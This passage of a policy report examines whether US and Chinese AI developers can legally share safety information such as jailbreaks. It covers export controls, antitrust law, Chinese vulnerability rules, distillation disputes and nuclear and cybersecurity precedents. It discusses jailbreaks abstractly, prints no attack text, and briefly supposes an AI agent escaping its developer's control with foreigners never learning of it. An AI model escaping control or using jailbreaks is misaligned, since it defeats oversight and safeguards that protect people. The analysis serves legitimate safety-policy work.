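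Anthropic's evidence came from its own logs, which outsiders can't check. The company also had an interest in the matter, since it supports export controls on chips and used the announcement to argue for them. Still, the basic accusation seems well founded. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google had released information about similar operations, and called the evidence strong. In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models to train their own in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

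It is much less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Toner, who directs a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, thought distillation unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and warned against underrating Chinese engineers. The figures for DeepSeek support her. Even at a generous 2,000 words each, its 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million words, while developers train leading models on trillions. Carefully chosen examples can improve a model far more than their share of the text suggests, but this is still a small operation. On the same assumption, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion words, a large amount of specialised training data.

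### The Chinese replies

None of the three companies appears to have published a detailed answer to Anthropic. The most prominent replies have come from China's Ministry of Commerce. In July 2026 the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). On 9 September it rejected the American agencies' charge against six Chinese companies, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

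The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts. The countercharge has a similar weakness, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and an American company does nothing covert by training on one whose licence allows it. The ministry could reasonably reply that American companies wrote the terms of service they accuse others of breaking, and that it is strange to call a breach of contract a national security threat.

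### From pooling safety data to pooling data on Chinese companies

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms. Two days later, FDD's policy brief *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) described the arrangement as an announced plan and added that the companies would publicly report Chinese distillation attempts. The Forum's news list has no such announcement. Some cooperation had begun earlier. In February, Anthropic said that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, and that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

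The arrangement fits the Forum's agreement reasonably well, because someone who uses fake accounts to get round a ban on access from China is gaining unauthorised access and so counts as a threat. Meserole himself made the link to safety in June, when he argued in testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives that efforts to secure American infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

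Developers also have unusually good incentives to share lists of suspicious accounts. Anthropic gives up very little by passing on such a list, because it reveals nothing about weaknesses in Claude. Anthropic benefits directly if OpenAI blocks the same reseller, since a copied model competes with both of them. It is therefore unsurprising that the best-documented exchange between named Forum members protects their revenue. There is no comparable public account of one member warning another about a jailbreak.

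Members of the Forum now exchange information about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, among other subjects. Admitting any of these companies would give it access to information about its own suspected conduct, unless the Forum set up a separate channel for other safety information. A Senate bill to ease antitrust limits on sharing safety information would similarly cover attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, along with loss of control and cyber and biological threats, according to Claims Journal.

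In the invented example, the dispute raises the cost of sending. Suppose that A is American and B Chinese, and A fears that B will use a jailbreak to extract more from A's model, or that sending it will bring trouble in Washington. If A puts this cost at $12 million and B has similar fears, each loses $2 million when both share. Trust and repeated dealings can't make sharing worthwhile then, because both are better off if neither shares. Sharing can become worthwhile again only if the cost falls below the $10 million benefit, for instance because they share only information that is useless for copying or attacking a model.

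Much safety information can be shared without giving away trade secrets. Toner listed information that developers should disclose more of, including the results of risk tests and their reasons for thinking their safeguards sufficient, and observed that it overlaps very little with trade secrets. She warned against using intellectual property as an excuse for silence. She was discussing disclosure to the American government and public, and test results on a model's hacking ability may well be too sensitive to share with China. Her main point still holds for exchange between companies, since explaining how a developer tested a model for deception doesn't help a rival copy the model.

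### Whether a Chinese company could join

The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria don't mention nationality. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has a record of taking safety seriously, and that it will contribute work and money for at least three years.

The leading Chinese developers would probably meet the Forum's capability requirement for membership. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. This is much easier to meet than the Seoul definition, which requires a model to match the most advanced in existence. The best Chinese models are well under a year behind the leading models, even in hacking, so they should comfortably outperform models released a year ago.

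The safety record requirement would be harder to meet. An applicant must have publicly disclosed guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. Zhipu and MiniMax have not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the December 2024 Commitments, which contain no promise to stop a release. Zhipu could fix its documentation fairly quickly, but it would also have to persuade an organisation overseen by its American competitors to accept its application.

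There is no public sign that a Chinese company has applied to join the Forum or that the Forum has invited one. A company could have applied privately, since the Forum might not announce an application it turned down. The Forum has announced no new members since Amazon and Meta in May 2024, according to the news listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral are not members either.

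In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. It has not named the companies or reported any results. A pilot wouldn't necessarily require the three-year commitment or a board seat, so it is the most realistic way for a Chinese developer to receive a warning from the Forum. For example, the Forum could send Alibaba one jailbreak that works on Qwen, limit its use to fixing the flaw, and see whether Alibaba shared anything useful in return. The Forum will more likely begin with a company such as xAI or Mistral, because their participation would raise fewer legal questions and no member has publicly accused them of running thousands of fake accounts.

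## Laws that restrict sending safety information across the border

A Forum member that wanted to warn a Chinese developer would first have its lawyers check whether the law allowed it. Suppose again that OpenAI has found the water-treatment jailbreak, which also works on Zhipu's GLM, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows about it. American export law would be the biggest obstacle to emailing Zhipu the wording and an explanation of why it works. If Zhipu found the flaw and wanted to tell OpenAI, the main obstacle would be a Chinese regulation on software vulnerabilities, which has a useful exception.

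### Zhipu's place on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine related companies on the Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its stated reason, published in the US government's official journal, Federal Register (2025), was that they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice doesn't describe any particular project. Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis and that the company already had the core technology it needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. A day after the listing, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that it would damage the company's cooperation abroad.

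Zhipu appears to still be on the Entity List. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, marks the listing as in force in *BIS amendment to the Entity List in the Export Administration Regulations*, and there is no public sign that Commerce has removed the company since. Removal is harder than listing because the committee that decides, which includes State, Defense and other departments, adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. American policy towards Zhipu wasn't softening in late 2026 either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported in November that new American limits on computing outside China might delay Zhipu's next model until 2027.

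*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Unless DeepSeek has been added since, OpenAI could probably send it the same email without a licence.

### Whether the email needs a licence

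Companies need a licence to export anything "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, to Zhipu. This covers much more than the sensitive goods most people associate with export controls, including ordinary American technology that a company could send to most Chinese customers without a licence. The regulations define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using or repairing an item.

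The definition of technology doesn't mention jailbreaks or AI models, but it covers information necessary to repair an item, and software is an item. An explanation of why a safeguard fails, with advice on fixing it, looks a lot like such information. A warning that tells Zhipu to test how GLM handles questions about water-treatment plants probably isn't technology, because it contains no technical detail. The text of a jailbreak alone falls between these cases. OpenAI could argue that a sentence anyone can type into a chatbot isn't necessary for repair, while an official could reply that Zhipu can't fix the flaw without it.

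The government's treatment of Huawei supports the stricter reading. After listing Huawei in 2019, Commerce issued a temporary licence that, among other things, allowed companies to tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its equipment. In August 2020 it added a narrower version of that permission to the list itself. Officials probably would not have done this if such messages never needed a licence. The Zhipu entries in the Federal Register contain no similar exception, though Commerce could add one modelled on Huawei's.

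OpenAI could apply for a licence, but the entries set a "presumption of denial", so it would need an unusually good case. The regulations allow up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. By then, OpenAI would probably have fixed its own model, and attackers might have found the wording themselves.

OpenAI can legally read a message from Zhipu about a safety problem, since the Entity List restricts what Americans send. It can also thank Zhipu and say that it has fixed the problem, but a reply that explains the fix could need a licence.

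### Published information and standards work

The easiest legal way to share safety information across the border is to publish it. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the US export regulations, unclassified technology falls outside the regulations once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The exceptions, mainly for some encryption software, don't concern jailbreaks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has no authority over information published this way. According to BIS's introduction to the regulations, they don't affect items outside their scope.

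Anthropic has already made safety information available to Zhipu by publishing it, whether or not it meant to. It published test results showing that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 completed a software attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Developers can't safely publish a jailbreak that still works.

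Confidentiality makes the legal problem worse. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on the use of shared jailbreaks protect the sender but also keep the information unpublished. Even if Zhipu joined the Forum, the other members would probably still need licences to send it their technical findings.

The publication rule also covers manuscripts that researchers send to foreign co-authors, if they intend to make the contents public. Researchers at OpenAI and Zhipu could therefore exchange drafts of a joint paper on why safeguards fail. They couldn't safely rely on the rule to exchange a working jailbreak that they planned to leave out of the published version.

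A neighbouring BIS rule, "Patents and standards-related activity", makes it easier to develop common methods. It lets companies share less sensitive technology while developing a standard, even with companies on the Entity List, if they intend to publish the result. OpenAI could probably discuss with Zhipu how an international standard should measure resistance to jailbreaks. It would be much harder to justify giving Zhipu a collection of working jailbreaks as a contribution to the standard, unless the standard needed them.

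Developers will sometimes withhold safety information because their lawyers are cautious. A wilful violation of export law can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, while nobody at OpenAI will be punished for failing to warn Zhipu. A lawyer will therefore usually advise against sending even a vague warning, which is probably legal.

### Antitrust law

Zhipu and OpenAI compete, so OpenAI's lawyers would also consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as automatically illegal, but generally judge an exchange of information by its likely effect on competition. Sharing prices or release dates would be risky because the companies could use them to coordinate. Sharing a jailbreak is much less risky, since fixing it improves both products without revealing either company's future prices.

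In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. Neither the statement nor a favourable reply prevents customers from suing, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

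The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when they share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, and it protects them from some lawsuits over the sharing. The exemption can cover foreign companies, but not bodies that a foreign government directs and controls. Zhipu would deny that it is such a body, but an American lawyer who had read the reasons for its placement on the US Entity List might be less sure.

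The act covers some AI flaws but not others. Its definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, meaning a control that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. A prompt that makes an agent leak a customer's passwords clearly fits, but one that makes a chatbot explain how to culture a pathogen doesn't, because it harms no computer or data. The waterworks jailbreak is harder to classify, since the attack code threatens a computer system but the safeguard that fails is part of the model.

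The act's protections may also have expired. Congress first set them to end on 30 September 2025, let them lapse, and then revived them for short periods. The extension it passed early in 2026 ran to 30 September of that year, so unless Congress renewed the act again, it doesn't protect a message sent that December. A lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal, but companies would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, under which a jailbreak report is still fairly safe. Renewing the act wouldn't remove the need for an export licence, because the exemption applies only to antitrust law.

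### The lawsuit over slowing down

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 gave company lawyers a new reason for caution. A group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports their claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

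The subscribers will have to show an agreement, and public statements are fairly weak evidence of one. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs can't proceed merely by alleging that competitors behaved alike. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them. But the claim would be much stronger if the companies had privately promised each other to delay their next models, because customers would be getting new products later than they would have if the companies had kept competing.

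The lawsuit therefore has little bearing on OpenAI's email, as long as the email discusses only the flaw. If the engineer adds that both companies should hold back their next models until they have fixed the flaw, a lawyer will want to delete that sentence, even though a short joint delay may be the best response to a serious flaw. OpenAI can decide on its own to delay its next model, but then it alone bears the commercial cost.

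Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work needn't wait for one. They may both be right, about different kinds of talks. Companies can exchange jailbreaks under existing law, but an agreement on when to stop training would be much riskier without legal protection. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure lawyers about routine exchanges, but only an exemption written into law would reliably stop customers from suing over a coordinated pause.

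Zhipu would face a similar problem in China, where the Anti-Monopoly Law bans agreements between competitors to restrict the development of new technology, although it allows exemptions for some agreements that serve the public interest.

### When the email reaches Zhipu

If OpenAI gets its licence and sends the email, Zhipu may then have to tell the Chinese government. In July 2021, China's internet regulator, industry ministry (MIIT) and police ministry issued rules on vulnerabilities in "network products", and the rules took effect that September. According to Duan and Xie (2021) of the law firm Han Kun, the internet regulator coordinates supervision, while MIIT has general responsibility for it.

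A company that finds or is told of a vulnerability in a network product it makes must check the flaw, fix it and help users protect themselves, according to Mok's (2021) *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Under Article 7, the company must also report the flaw to MIIT's vulnerability platform within two days, including the technical details and the versions affected. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* adds that companies must keep a channel open for receiving reports and save the logs for at least six months.

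If these rules cover jailbreaks, MIIT would have the details of OpenAI's discovery within two days. Zhipu would be reporting a flaw in GLM, but officials could try the same wording on OpenAI's model, where it also works. *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, published in an Australian think tank's outlet, The Strategist, warns that the reporting duty could help Chinese cyber-espionage before a reported flaw is fixed. It cites research by the security company Recorded Future, which judged that the Chinese government very likely evaluates the vulnerabilities it knows about for use in spying.

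OpenAI can reduce this risk by fixing its own model before it warns Zhipu, but this delays the warning. If OpenAI can't fix the model quickly, it has a good reason not to warn Zhipu, even when American law permits the warning.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The 2021 rules cover hardware and software, but they don't mention AI models or define a vulnerability in enough detail to establish whether a flaw in a model counts as one. They clearly apply to a bug in the software that runs GLM on Zhipu's servers. It is less clear whether they apply to a jailbreak, because the software may be working as its programmers intended even though training failed to make the model refuse.

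Security experts outside China disagree about similar cases. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the definition behind CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws, which should instead list flaws in the applications built around models. *CVE-2024-48141* (2024), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, records that a crafted message to Zhipu's coding assistant CodeGeeX could expose a user's conversation. That flaw fits the usual definition because it affected an application and could expose private data. A prompt that gets Zhipu's GLM to write malicious code might not fit, since it leaks no data.

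Chinese institutions are moving towards treating AI flaws as vulnerabilities. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, a national vulnerability database, CNNVD, launched an alliance to govern how its members find, report and disclose AI flaws, according to the technology site ITBear (2026). In September, the security company Venustech said it was among the first technical supporters of a national AI vulnerability database. In December, China's police ministry told companies to guard against AI-specific vulnerabilities as well as ordinary ones. MIIT's platform has also been tightening its procedures. In November, it and other vulnerability-collection platforms signed a pact on how they collect, assess and release information about flaws, according to 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026), a Chinese business report.

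None of these steps explicitly extends the 2021 rules to jailbreaks. Taken together, though, they would probably lead a Zhipu lawyer to advise reporting a serious jailbreak to MIIT, since the company loses little by over-reporting to its own government.

### When Zhipu writes to OpenAI

Article 9 of the same rules bans people who find or collect vulnerabilities from giving undisclosed ones to foreign organisations or individuals other than the affected product's provider. Zhipu may therefore tell OpenAI about a flaw in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. If the rules cover jailbreaks, Zhipu may not tell OpenAI about an undisclosed one in its own model, GLM.

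The waterworks wording works on both gpt-oss and GLM, so sending it to OpenAI is permitted as a report about gpt-oss but may be forbidden as a report about GLM. Zhipu's safest course is to test the wording on gpt-oss, describe the result and leave GLM out of the email. OpenAI would get the information it needs to fix its own model, and might well guess that the wording also works on GLM. Zhipu couldn't send the same report to Anthropic, which doesn't provide gpt-oss. To warn Anthropic under the exception, Zhipu would first have to show that the wording works on Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China.

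The Strategist reads Article 9 as a general ban on sharing vulnerability information with foreigners other than the vendor. The article could also be read more narrowly, because it opens by addressing those who release such information to the public through websites, media, conferences or contests. A private email may therefore fall outside the ban, but a Chinese company would be taking a large risk by relying on that reading.

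Publishing a security flaw is also harder in China than in the United States. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* notes that researchers may not disclose details before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to release a fix. Under Article 9, researchers who think earlier publication is necessary must consult the vendor and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which assess the case first. So Zhipu can't avoid the limit on private messages by immediately posting an unfixed flaw online.

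Zhipu already seems to use the exception for ordinary software. Its public vulnerability ledger lists 2,436 flaws, of which 53 are public. The public ones include flaws in Apple's Safari browser and the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems. Most of those on the ledger's front page have both a Chinese catalogue number and an international one. The ledger doesn't show when Zhipu told the foreign developers or whether it told Chinese officials first. Still, the public entries suggest that a listed Chinese AI company can get flaw reports to foreign software makers. The front-page entries concern conventional software, so they don't show whether Zhipu would also report a jailbreak to a foreign developer.

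Chinese law requires a warning in one case, when a company finds a vulnerability in a component it got from another supplier. Under Article 7, the company must notify that supplier immediately. If Zhipu built a product on an American company's software and found a flaw in that software, it would have to tell the American company.

### China's new export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, in Notice 48. The commerce ministry said the list would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find vulnerabilities. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries had not issued a final list by 22 October, according to EconoTimes.

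Until the final list takes effect, companies must already register with the commerce ministry before exporting a technology on the draft list. Notice 48 applies this requirement to transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes that put a technology's owner under foreign control, and any other case the ministry specifies. Companies must register the recipient, country, purpose and expected value of the export. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

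Zhipu probably wouldn't need to register to send a single jailbreak, since it would be sending a finding without transferring or licensing a technology. The ministry also explains that the controls don't cover products made with a controlled technology. A flaw report is arguably a product of the tool that found the flaw, though the ministry may have had physical goods in mind. If Zhipu licensed OpenAI the tool that found its 2,436 flaws, Zhipu would probably have to register now and get a licence later.

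The proposal is more lenient toward open research. It exempts technology that companies have already released as open source or described in academic papers, and according to Xinhua, exports for open-source releases and international standards would get near-automatic approval. Developers would need a licence to install restricted models abroad, with easier terms for models on their own foreign cloud. The ministries would ban exports of some models, including those trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

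Using a restricted model remotely doesn't count as exporting it, so Zhipu could let OpenAI test an unreleased GLM model over the internet without a Chinese technology-export licence, much as OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. OpenAI could publish what it found, but under American law it would probably need a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished technical report on Zhipu's own model.

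### Data security and state secrets

Chinese data law is more likely to restrict sharing incident reports and lists of suspicious accounts than sharing jailbreaks. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to protect data according to its importance (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The internet regulator must generally assess "important data" before companies send it abroad. Under rules from March 2024, companies need not treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told them it is important or publicly designated it as such. A single jailbreak is unlikely to count as important data, but logs from an attack on a Chinese power company might.

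The law also bans companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without permission. OpenAI is not a court or a law-enforcement body, but Zhipu's lawyers might worry that it would pass the logs to the FBI.

Lists of accounts usually contain personal information. The 2024 rules exempt transfers that cover fewer than 100,000 people a year and include no sensitive details from the main approval procedures, but companies may still have to inform the people concerned and get their consent. This would be impractical if the accounts belonged to a ransomware gang. Zhipu might find another legal basis, or remove the names and send only a description of the gang's methods. In the other direction, a US Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts some transfers of Americans' personal data to China. It applies to bulk data, and the threshold for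 basic identifiers is 100,000 people, so a short list from OpenAI would normally be well below it.

State secrets law is the hardest to assess from outside. China's revised law took effect in May 2024 and bans sending state secrets abroad without approval. A flaw in a commercial chatbot isn't automatically a state secret, but it could become one if Zhipu found it while working for the military, or if an authorised agency classified it after Zhipu reported it. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also covers unclassified documents and data that concern national security and interests. Neither law mentions flaws in AI models, and both are vague enough to give Zhipu a reason to ask an official before sending anything about an attack on infrastructure, even where no rule clearly requires it.

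The table applies these rules to Zhipu. The information is unpublished unless marked otherwise, and "licence" in the middle column means an American export licence. Most of the "licence" entries would probably be "free" for DeepSeek, which was not on the Entity List in June 2026.

| Information | American developer to Zhipu | Zhipu to American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper, test result or model weights | free | free |
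| General warning without technical detail | probably free | probably free, unless it concerns a state secret |
| Jailbreak in the recipient's model | probably licence | free under the 2021 rules |
| Jailbreak in the sender's own model | probably licence | unclear; banned if the 2021 rules cover jailbreaks |
| Flaw in the recipient's ordinary software | probably licence | free under the 2021 rules |
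| Flaw in another company's ordinary software | probably licence | banned until public |
| Test method for a standard that will be published | mostly free | free, or near-automatic approval if the proposed controls cover it |
| Tool that finds vulnerabilities with AI | licence | registration now if on the draft list; licence proposed |
| Detailed results of dangerous-capability tests | probably licence | unclear |
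| Technical report on an incident | probably licence | unclear; permission if it contains important data or state secrets |
| Short list of suspicious accounts | unclear | unclear; personal data rules apply |
| Proposal to delay both companies' models | antitrust risk in both countries | antitrust risk in both countries |

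## Two earlier cases: nuclear operators and computer security teams

Companies in two other fields have exchanged sensitive safety information across political divides for decades. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has brought Western and Russian plant operators together since 1989. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) includes American and Chinese companies, but it suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2019 because of American export rules.

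### The operators' association

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. On 15 May 1989, nuclear operators met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Nearly all of the 150 authorities that ran nuclear plants, in 31 countries, attended, according to organisers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". WANO says it now has more than 125 members, which operate over 460 reactors.

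WANO copied many of its programmes from an association that American operators founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Eighteen months before that accident, in 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They noticed in time, but nobody clearly warned the staff at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. When the same kind of valve stuck there, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

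WANO's event reports are meant to pass on such warnings. A plant's staff describe what happened, why it happened and what they changed, and WANO shares the report with other members. WANO also combines lessons from several events into Significant Operating Experience Reports, which recommend changes to all members. The first, in 1998, was about tracking the status of safety systems, so that staff know, for example, whether a pump is ready to run.

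In a peer review, a team from other members' plants visits a plant, watches people work and tells the managers what it found. The first took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992, and WANO had done 200 by 2003. The visitors can find problems that nobody has reported, because they may notice a bad habit that the plant's own staff no longer see. They also take ideas back to their own plants.

Members keep these exchanges confidential. Tom Mitchell, a former WANO chairman, told World Nuclear News (*WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*) that the association works best when operators can talk openly and directly with each other. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine industries and found that few try both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies accountable, because the threat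 of a fine discourages reports. But confidentiality also keeps the public from seeing which plants did badly.

### Why operators take part

WANO has no power to close a plant. Its members take part mainly because an accident at another operator's plant can lead to the closure of their own. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany shut down eight reactors within months, although their operators had done nothing wrong that year. WANO's members also wanted a better public image, according to the Los Angeles Times, and staying outside the association would have made a company look bad.

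An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the incentive to share. Suppose a plant is worth $2 billion to its owner, and a serious accident abroad would have a 10% chance of closing it. An event report that lowers the chance of such an accident by one in 10,000 saves the sender an expected $2 billion × 0.1 × 0.0001 = $20,000. If the report costs $10,000 in staff time, the operator should send it even if it gets nothing in return. The operator would lose money by giving in to the temptation to withhold, which makes sharing between AI companies so fragile.

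### Whether WANO made reactors safer

There is little independent evidence of WANO's effect on safety. On the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, WANO (2026) wrote that the industry had made progress on safety since WANO was founded. This is probably true, but it doesn't show how much of the progress was due to WANO. Regulators also became stricter after Chernobyl, and engineers modified the Soviet-designed reactors. Nearly every operator joined at the start, so there is no group of non-members to compare with members.

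Counting accidents doesn't help much either. The two accidents that drove the industry to organise happened in the decade before WANO's founding, and only Fukushima has been comparable in the 37 years since. But operators founded WANO because of an accident, so the years before it were bound to include a serious one. Such accidents are also too rare to give a good estimate of the underlying risk.

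Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, was a WANO member. After the accident, WANO set up a commission of 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries. According to WANO, some of the areas the commission identified for attention were direct responses to the accident, while others were meant to strengthen and restructure the association itself. So WANO's own leaders didn't think the existing exchange had been good enough. The case for WANO rests more on how it works than on measured results. Warnings like the one from Davis-Besse are worth having, and WANO gives operators a routine way to send them.

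### The governments' convention

Governments had made their own arrangement by then. The Soviet Union didn't announce the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish plant detected its fallout two days later. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. It took effect a month later and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

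The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, text from the Centre for International Law) sets out quite specific duties. If an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the amount released, the weather and any protective measures, and update this information as the emergency develops. Every government must also name a continuously available point of contact.

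| | 1986 convention | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends information | governments | plant operators |
| What prompts it | an accident that could affect another country | events of many kinds, including near misses; planned visits |
| Who receives it | affected countries and the IAEA, which informs others | other operators |
| Duty | legal | membership |
| Speed | immediate notice, then updates | as fast as the lesson requires |
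| Secrecy | unrestricted, unless the sender asks for confidence | confidential |
| Main purpose | protecting people from this accident | preventing the next one |

The convention would not have required anyone to report the stuck valve in Ohio, because no radioactive material threatened to cross a border. WANO has no authority to tell the people of another country to stay indoors, but a government that receives a notification can tell its own people to do so, even if it doesn't understand the technical fault. Governments also take part in learning from incidents. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA runs three incident reporting systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

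The convention settles several matters that the US and China left open in September 2026, including what counts as an accident, what a government must report and who receives the notification. It still lets the notifying government judge whether a release could matter to another country. Its list of facilities covers any reactor but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, governments may report other nuclear accidents but don't have to. The comparable gap for AI is military systems.

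A government that hides a nuclear accident also runs a high risk of being found out, as the Soviet Union was, because radiation drifts across borders and instruments can detect it. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and the developer quietly stops it, foreigners may never know. The AI channel would therefore depend much more on honesty than the nuclear one does.

### How FIRST works

FIRST grew out of the response to the "Wank worm", a program that spread through computers in 1989, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. Its members are the teams that governments, companies and universities call when somebody breaks into their computers. FIRST had 492 member teams in 92 countries when it suspended Huawei. By January 2026 it had more than 820 in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber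 defence* (2026).

If an attack on a bank in Madrid comes from a server in Shenzhen, the bank's team needs to reach someone there who can shut the server down and won't warn the attacker. FIRST makes this easier by vetting its members. According to a FIRST presentation (2017), an applicant needs two sponsors among existing members and then has a site visit. Members discuss threats confidentially over secure channels. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard FIRST maintains, they can mark a message with a colour to show how far the recipient may pass it on. Red means it is for the named recipients only.

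Many members compete fiercely. TechNode (2019) lists Google, Apple, Cisco and Alibaba among the members, and Cisco and Huawei sell rival network equipment. Still, warning others that a gang is using a particular server does the sender little harm, because the warning is about the attacker and reveals almost nothing about the sender's products.

### Huawei's suspension

Huawei says its product security team joined FIRST in 2010. On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List. FIRST suspended Huawei in early September, after the department changed the rules again in August. A memo to members cited legal advice about those changes, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

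The suspension kept Huawei out of FIRST's special interest groups, where members exchange details of threats, and off an automated platform for sharing information about malware. FierceTelecom adds that the suspension could also make it harder for Huawei to fix holes in its own systems. People could still email Huawei's security team, and the temporary licence that Commerce had issued let American companies report flaws in Huawei's equipment, so Huawei could still hear about its own flaws. But it lost access to members' discussion of flaws in other companies' products, which a team that defends networks also needs because attackers reuse their methods against different vendors. No attack is publicly known to have succeeded because of the suspension, though such a case would be hard to recognise.

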